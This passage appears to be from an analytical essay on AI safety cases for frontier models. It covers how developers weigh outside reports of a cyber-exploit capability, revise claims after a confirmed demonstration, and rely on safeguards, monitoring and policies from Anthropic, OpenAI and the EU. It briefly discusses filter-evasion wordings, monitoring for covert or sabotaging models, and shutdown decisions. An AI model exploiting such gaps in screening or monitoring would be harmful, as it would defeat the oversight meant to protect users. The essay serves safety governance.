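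When several reports arrive together, the developer has to decide which to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues would start with defeaters that challenge the logic of the argument, then those that would require the largest changes. They rank the rest by a score, which is higher if the defeater is more likely to be justified or would affect confidence more, and lower if it would take more effort to investigate. In their example, a doubt about how quickly monitoring would detect attacks scores 1.38 and one about whether managers would shut the system down scores 0.85, so monitoring would come first. The score adds probability to effect, so a likely but trivial doubt can outrank an unlikely but disastrous one. Multiplying the two would make more sense for dangerous capabilities.

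Fear of obstruction is a good reason to make checks fast and to ask for evidence, but not to ignore a report that comes with a log and a working exploit.

### Developers' motivated reasoning

The probabilistic approach has the opposite weakness. A developer that wants to release its model can keep its claim by choosing a ratio of 10 instead of 500 and treating three similar campaigns as independent, and both choices would look like calculations.

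Barrett and colleagues regard writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, in which people work towards a conclusion they already want. For example, they say a developer might choose tests that are less likely to bring out a dangerous capability. They propose giving other people the job of attacking the case, much as a court has both a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The team that wrote the case looks for faults first, then colleagues who did not work on it, and finally outsiders. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved said it helped that the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

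They are optimistic to expect the opposing biases to largely cancel out when one side controls the model, the logs and the budget. A court also has a judge, whereas an AI developer often has the final say in its own case. Outside challengers need enough access to repeat the disputed test, and someone other than the developer should decide whether an objection has been answered.

Before the first campaign, the developer can also publish its starting odds, the measured detection rate of each campaign, its reasons for treating the campaigns as independent and the value of L. It can state which checks would give a positive report a ratio of 10 and which would give it 500. These commitments leave the developer much less freedom to adjust the numbers when a report arrives. Reviewers can also ask whether the developer would accept the same log as proof of a useful skill it wanted to advertise.

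Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater, such as a false positive report, should raise a developer's confidence above its original level. Bayes' rule suggests that refutation alone should not. In the running case, discovering that the model copied its exploit removes the report from the calculation, and the probability that the model has the capability returns to 6%. It falls further only if the investigation also included a new test that could have found the capability and did not. If a fourth independent campaign used the outside team's tools, had a 60% detection rate and found nothing, the probability would fall to about 2.5%.

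## Revising the safety case after a confirmed demonstration

Suppose the outside team's report survives every check. A second team, working in its own test environment, gets the model to write a working exploit for an unpublished flaw, and the logs show no human hints. The developer now has to revise its safety case, which it can do in five steps:

1. Mark the refuted claim as false, and every claim that depends on it as unsupported.
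2. Find out why the earlier tests missed the capability.
3. Find every other negative result that relied on the same method.
4. Repair the method and rerun those tests.
5. Narrow the claim, or stop relying on inability and argue from safeguards instead.

A developer that skipped from step 1 to step 5 would correct one sentence but leave in place other results that may have the same fault.

In the running case, the claim "The model cannot exploit this class of flaws" is now false, so the claim that depended on it, "Releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk", is unsupported. The developer should keep the old wording and evidence in a dated record so that readers can see what changed. It also has to decide at once what to do about people who already use the model, because steps 2 to 4 may take weeks. For example, it could restrict security work to vetted customers until those steps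 are finished.

### Why the tests missed it

The developer may have been unlucky, or its tests may have missed the capability because they lacked the debugger that the outside team used. To find out which, the developer could make 3,000 attempts with its original tools and 3,000 with the debugger added, which would cost $120,000 at $20 an attempt.

Suppose there are no successes without the debugger and nine with it. If the debugger made no difference, the chance that all nine would come from the half of the attempts that used it is one in 512, so the debugger almost certainly helps. But the success rate with it is only about 0.3%, and at that rate 300 attempts would produce no successes 41% of the time. The original tests therefore had too few attempts as well as the wrong tools. A 95% chance of detecting a success rate of 0.3% requires about 1,000 attempts.

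The developer should also ask why nobody noticed the missing tool. In the public log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a review from October 2024 that found some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answered and taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, but it began to track such gaps. It also lengthened the interval between test rounds from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation. If the developer in the running case left out the debugger because of a deadline, it should recheck every other test that had the same deadline.

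### One fault in many branches

Engineers in other industries have faced the same kind of discovery. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) describes a safety case whose owners learned, after issuing it, that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment.

A safety case is usually drawn as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the ends of the branches. The tree connects each test result to the claim it supports, but not to other results from the same instrument. If that instrument proves unreliable, readers can't tell from the diagram which claims have lost their support. The same problem arises when an untrained test engineer or a careless reviewer worked on several of the results.

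Hobbs and colleagues propose labelling each piece of evidence with the people who produced and approved it, the equipment they used, and the times of submission and approval. A program can then treat everything with a particular label as doubtful and recalculate confidence in the main claim. They tried this on an example safety case with 58 claims and 42 pieces of evidence, for a system that controls a train's speed. The program flagged that a reviewer, Jane Green, had approved a 29-page report less than three hours after a colleague submitted it. She had also approved almost all the other test reports, and treating her approvals as doubtful reduced confidence in the main claim by 67.68%.

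The useful finding is that so much of the argument depended on one person. The exact percentage means little because it depends on confidence levels that people have to estimate, and Hobbs and colleagues treat those levels only as starting points for comparison.

When several pieces of evidence independently support the same claim, Hobbs and colleagues combine them with a formula called a noisy-OR:

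confidence = 1 − (1 − k) × (1 − x₁v₁) × (1 − x₂v₂) × …

Here x is the confidence in a piece of evidence, v is how strongly that evidence would support the claim if it were sound, and k is the confidence in the claim without any of the evidence. Suppose xv is 0.6 for each of the developer's three campaigns and k is zero. Confidence in the claim is then 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If the developer discards one campaign, confidence falls to 84%. If the labels show that all three campaigns used the same set of tools, which lacked a debugger, and the developer discards them all, confidence falls to zero.

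For AI tests, the labels should include the model version, the scaffold, the tools, the token limit, the prompts and the grading software. The developer might then find the following:

| Negative result | Connection to the fault | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown flaws in programs | Same tools, and a debugger would help | Rerun first |
| Writing malware that avoids detection | Same tools, and a debugger might help | Rerun |
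| Writing fraudulent emails | Same tools, but no program to debug | Keep, and record the reason |
| Planning an attack on a network | Different tools, but the same limit of 300 attempts | Check whether 300 is enough |
| Exploits by an older model still on sale | Same tools | Reopen that model's safety case |

Successes from tests that lacked a tool still count, because a missing tool doesn't make a model look more capable than it is. But faulty grading software could have produced false successes as well as false failures.

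Hobbs and colleagues intend developers to do this analysis before they issue a safety case. A developer that found most of its negative results depended on one scaffold could then repeat some of the tests with another. Hobbs and colleagues found it tedious to add the labels by hand, but AI testers already log most of the information needed.

The developer should first rerun the tests that the main claim depends on most. It should fix the number of attempts and the pass mark in advance, and use unpublished flaws. It should also check that the repaired method detects the capability in password-locked positive controls.

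### Narrowing the claim or relying on safeguards

The developer could fall back on its narrower claim, that a data analyst with $1,000 and any publicly available tools has less than a 1% chance of getting a working exploit. But if the debugger is public and the analyst can set it up, the developer can't defend that claim either. At the observed success rate of 0.3%, the 50 attempts the analyst can afford would have a 14% chance of producing at least one exploit. Nine successes in 3,000 attempts are compatible with a rate as low as 0.14%, but even that rate would give the analyst a 7% chance.

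The developer could narrow the claim again, perhaps to analysts with a budget of $50. But few attackers have so little money, so even if true, the claim would do little to show that the model is safe. The developer would do better to accept that the model has the capability and argue that safeguards will stop people from using it.

Anthropic's October 2024 plans for such safeguards had four layers: access controls, real-time screening of requests and answers by software, slower monitoring of past conversations, and a procedure for finding and closing ways around the other layers.

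Suppose the developer's screening software blocks 95% of requests for exploits. If each request has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the analyst's chance of success falls from 14% to about 0.75%. But if the analyst finds one wording that always gets through, all 50 attempts can use it, and the chance returns to 14%. The developer must therefore argue that the analyst won't find such a wording, which is another negative claim that one working example would refute. But the developer can usually block a new wording much faster than it can remove a capability from the model.

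A claim about safeguards needs the same precise limits as a claim that a model lacks a capability. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) expanded the list of people its "ASL-3" security measures did not have to stop, which had covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, to include sophisticated insiders in general. If one of them stole a model, the theft would do great harm but would not show that the measures had failed to meet the standard.

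A developer can combine both kinds of argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and separately that several kinds of catastrophic harm are likely to be mitigated even if a model is misaligned. If someone demonstrated such a capability, the claims about mitigation would not automatically fail, but Anthropic would have to check whether its monitoring had depended on the model being bad at acting covertly.

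### What the rules require

In their cyber inability template, Goemans and colleagues call for a revision protocol, which sets out how the developer will update the safety case when circumstances change, and an emergency protocol for taking the system offline quickly if there is evidence that the safety case is failing.

Both plans support the template's claim about novel attacks. The exploit in the running case is a conventional attack, and only people's knowledge of the model has changed. A developer that adopts the template should therefore state that a new finding about the model also triggers a revision. Even then, harm may spread faster than the developer can respond, or the developer may be reluctant to withdraw its product. It can't withdraw an open-weight model at all.

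The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign it must do a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and another whenever they are required to update its Model Report, the account of the model's risks that they give to the EU's AI Office. They can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is "still appropriate". After a confirmed demonstration, a developer can't know which parts are still appropriate until it has checked whether the fault that made earlier tests miss the capability also affects its other results.

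Signatories must also review their whole safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined it. A confirmed exploit could well qualify as such grounds, because the Code should be interpreted to serve its purpose of assessing and reducing risk. The Code's examples, which are not exhaustive, include serious incidents, near misses, and a model whose capabilities have materially changed. They don't include a successful outside test, and a capability that testers overlooked may not fit the last example because it may have been present all along.

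The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, and the AI Office assesses whether the developer has complied with the law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show compliance without following the Code. The European Commission's powers to demand information, access models and recall them were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

Anthropic's current rules are in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as the latest on its policy page when it updated the page on 2 December. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis of a single model in two situations:

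- It releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research than those models. It then has 30 days.

An outside demonstration involving a model that Anthropic has already released and analysed fits neither description. Anthropic could act on it immediately, but the policy would let the company wait until the next Risk Report.

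The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic. The report needs approval from the board and the Trust only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that other developers already create similar risks. External reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't block a decision.

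Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still applies. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach, when it published a separate document on Californian and European legal requirements. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions, with advice from an internal safety group.

None of these texts makes a single outside report decisive. The developer always judges first whether the report is good enough and how to respond, though in Europe a regulator can then challenge that judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reviewed the policies of 12 companies, before Anthropic rewrote its own in 2026, and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. The policies often left unclear who had the final say or a veto, and seven of the 12 gave internal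 auditors no role. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but a violation is hard to establish when the framework says only that the developer "may consider" a step.

### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

The companies have strengthened safeguards before anyone proved that a model had the dangerous capability. Anthropic's early policies set capability thresholds and a stricter set of safeguards for each. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy also committed the company to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the safeguards called ASL-3. Their rules for released models are mainly meant to stop people with modest skills and resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons.

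OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user. The company treated the agent as having "High" biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

In August 2026 OpenAI moved faster. It concluded from a few days of internal test results and expert opinions that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and announced this the next day. It paused some work, isolated its test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. Staff could then interrupt dangerous activity while the tests continued.

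In February, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but it could not tell whether they had passed them. The models passed most of the biology tests that Anthropic could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to argue strongly that it was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

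Anthropic found that this uncertainty left it with only a weak case for persuading governments and other companies to act. It cited this as one reason for rewriting its policy that month, along with slow government action and the fact that no company could achieve some safeguards alone. Under the new policy, Anthropic no longer commits to keeping risk acceptably low regardless of what its competitors do. A confirmed demonstration is now more certain to lead to a published risk analysis than to a pause.

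Anthropic took a comparable step with automated AI research. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, as it had promised for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

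METR has since disagreed with Anthropic about this kind of threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But after seeing a private version of the report, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

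Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research on 8 July, a week before the date of those models. Under the new wording, a model that speeds up research does not cross the threshold if overall progress stays constant or slows for other reasons. The company explained the change in its log, so readers can judge old and new conclusions against the definition that applied to each.

Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before that statement, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
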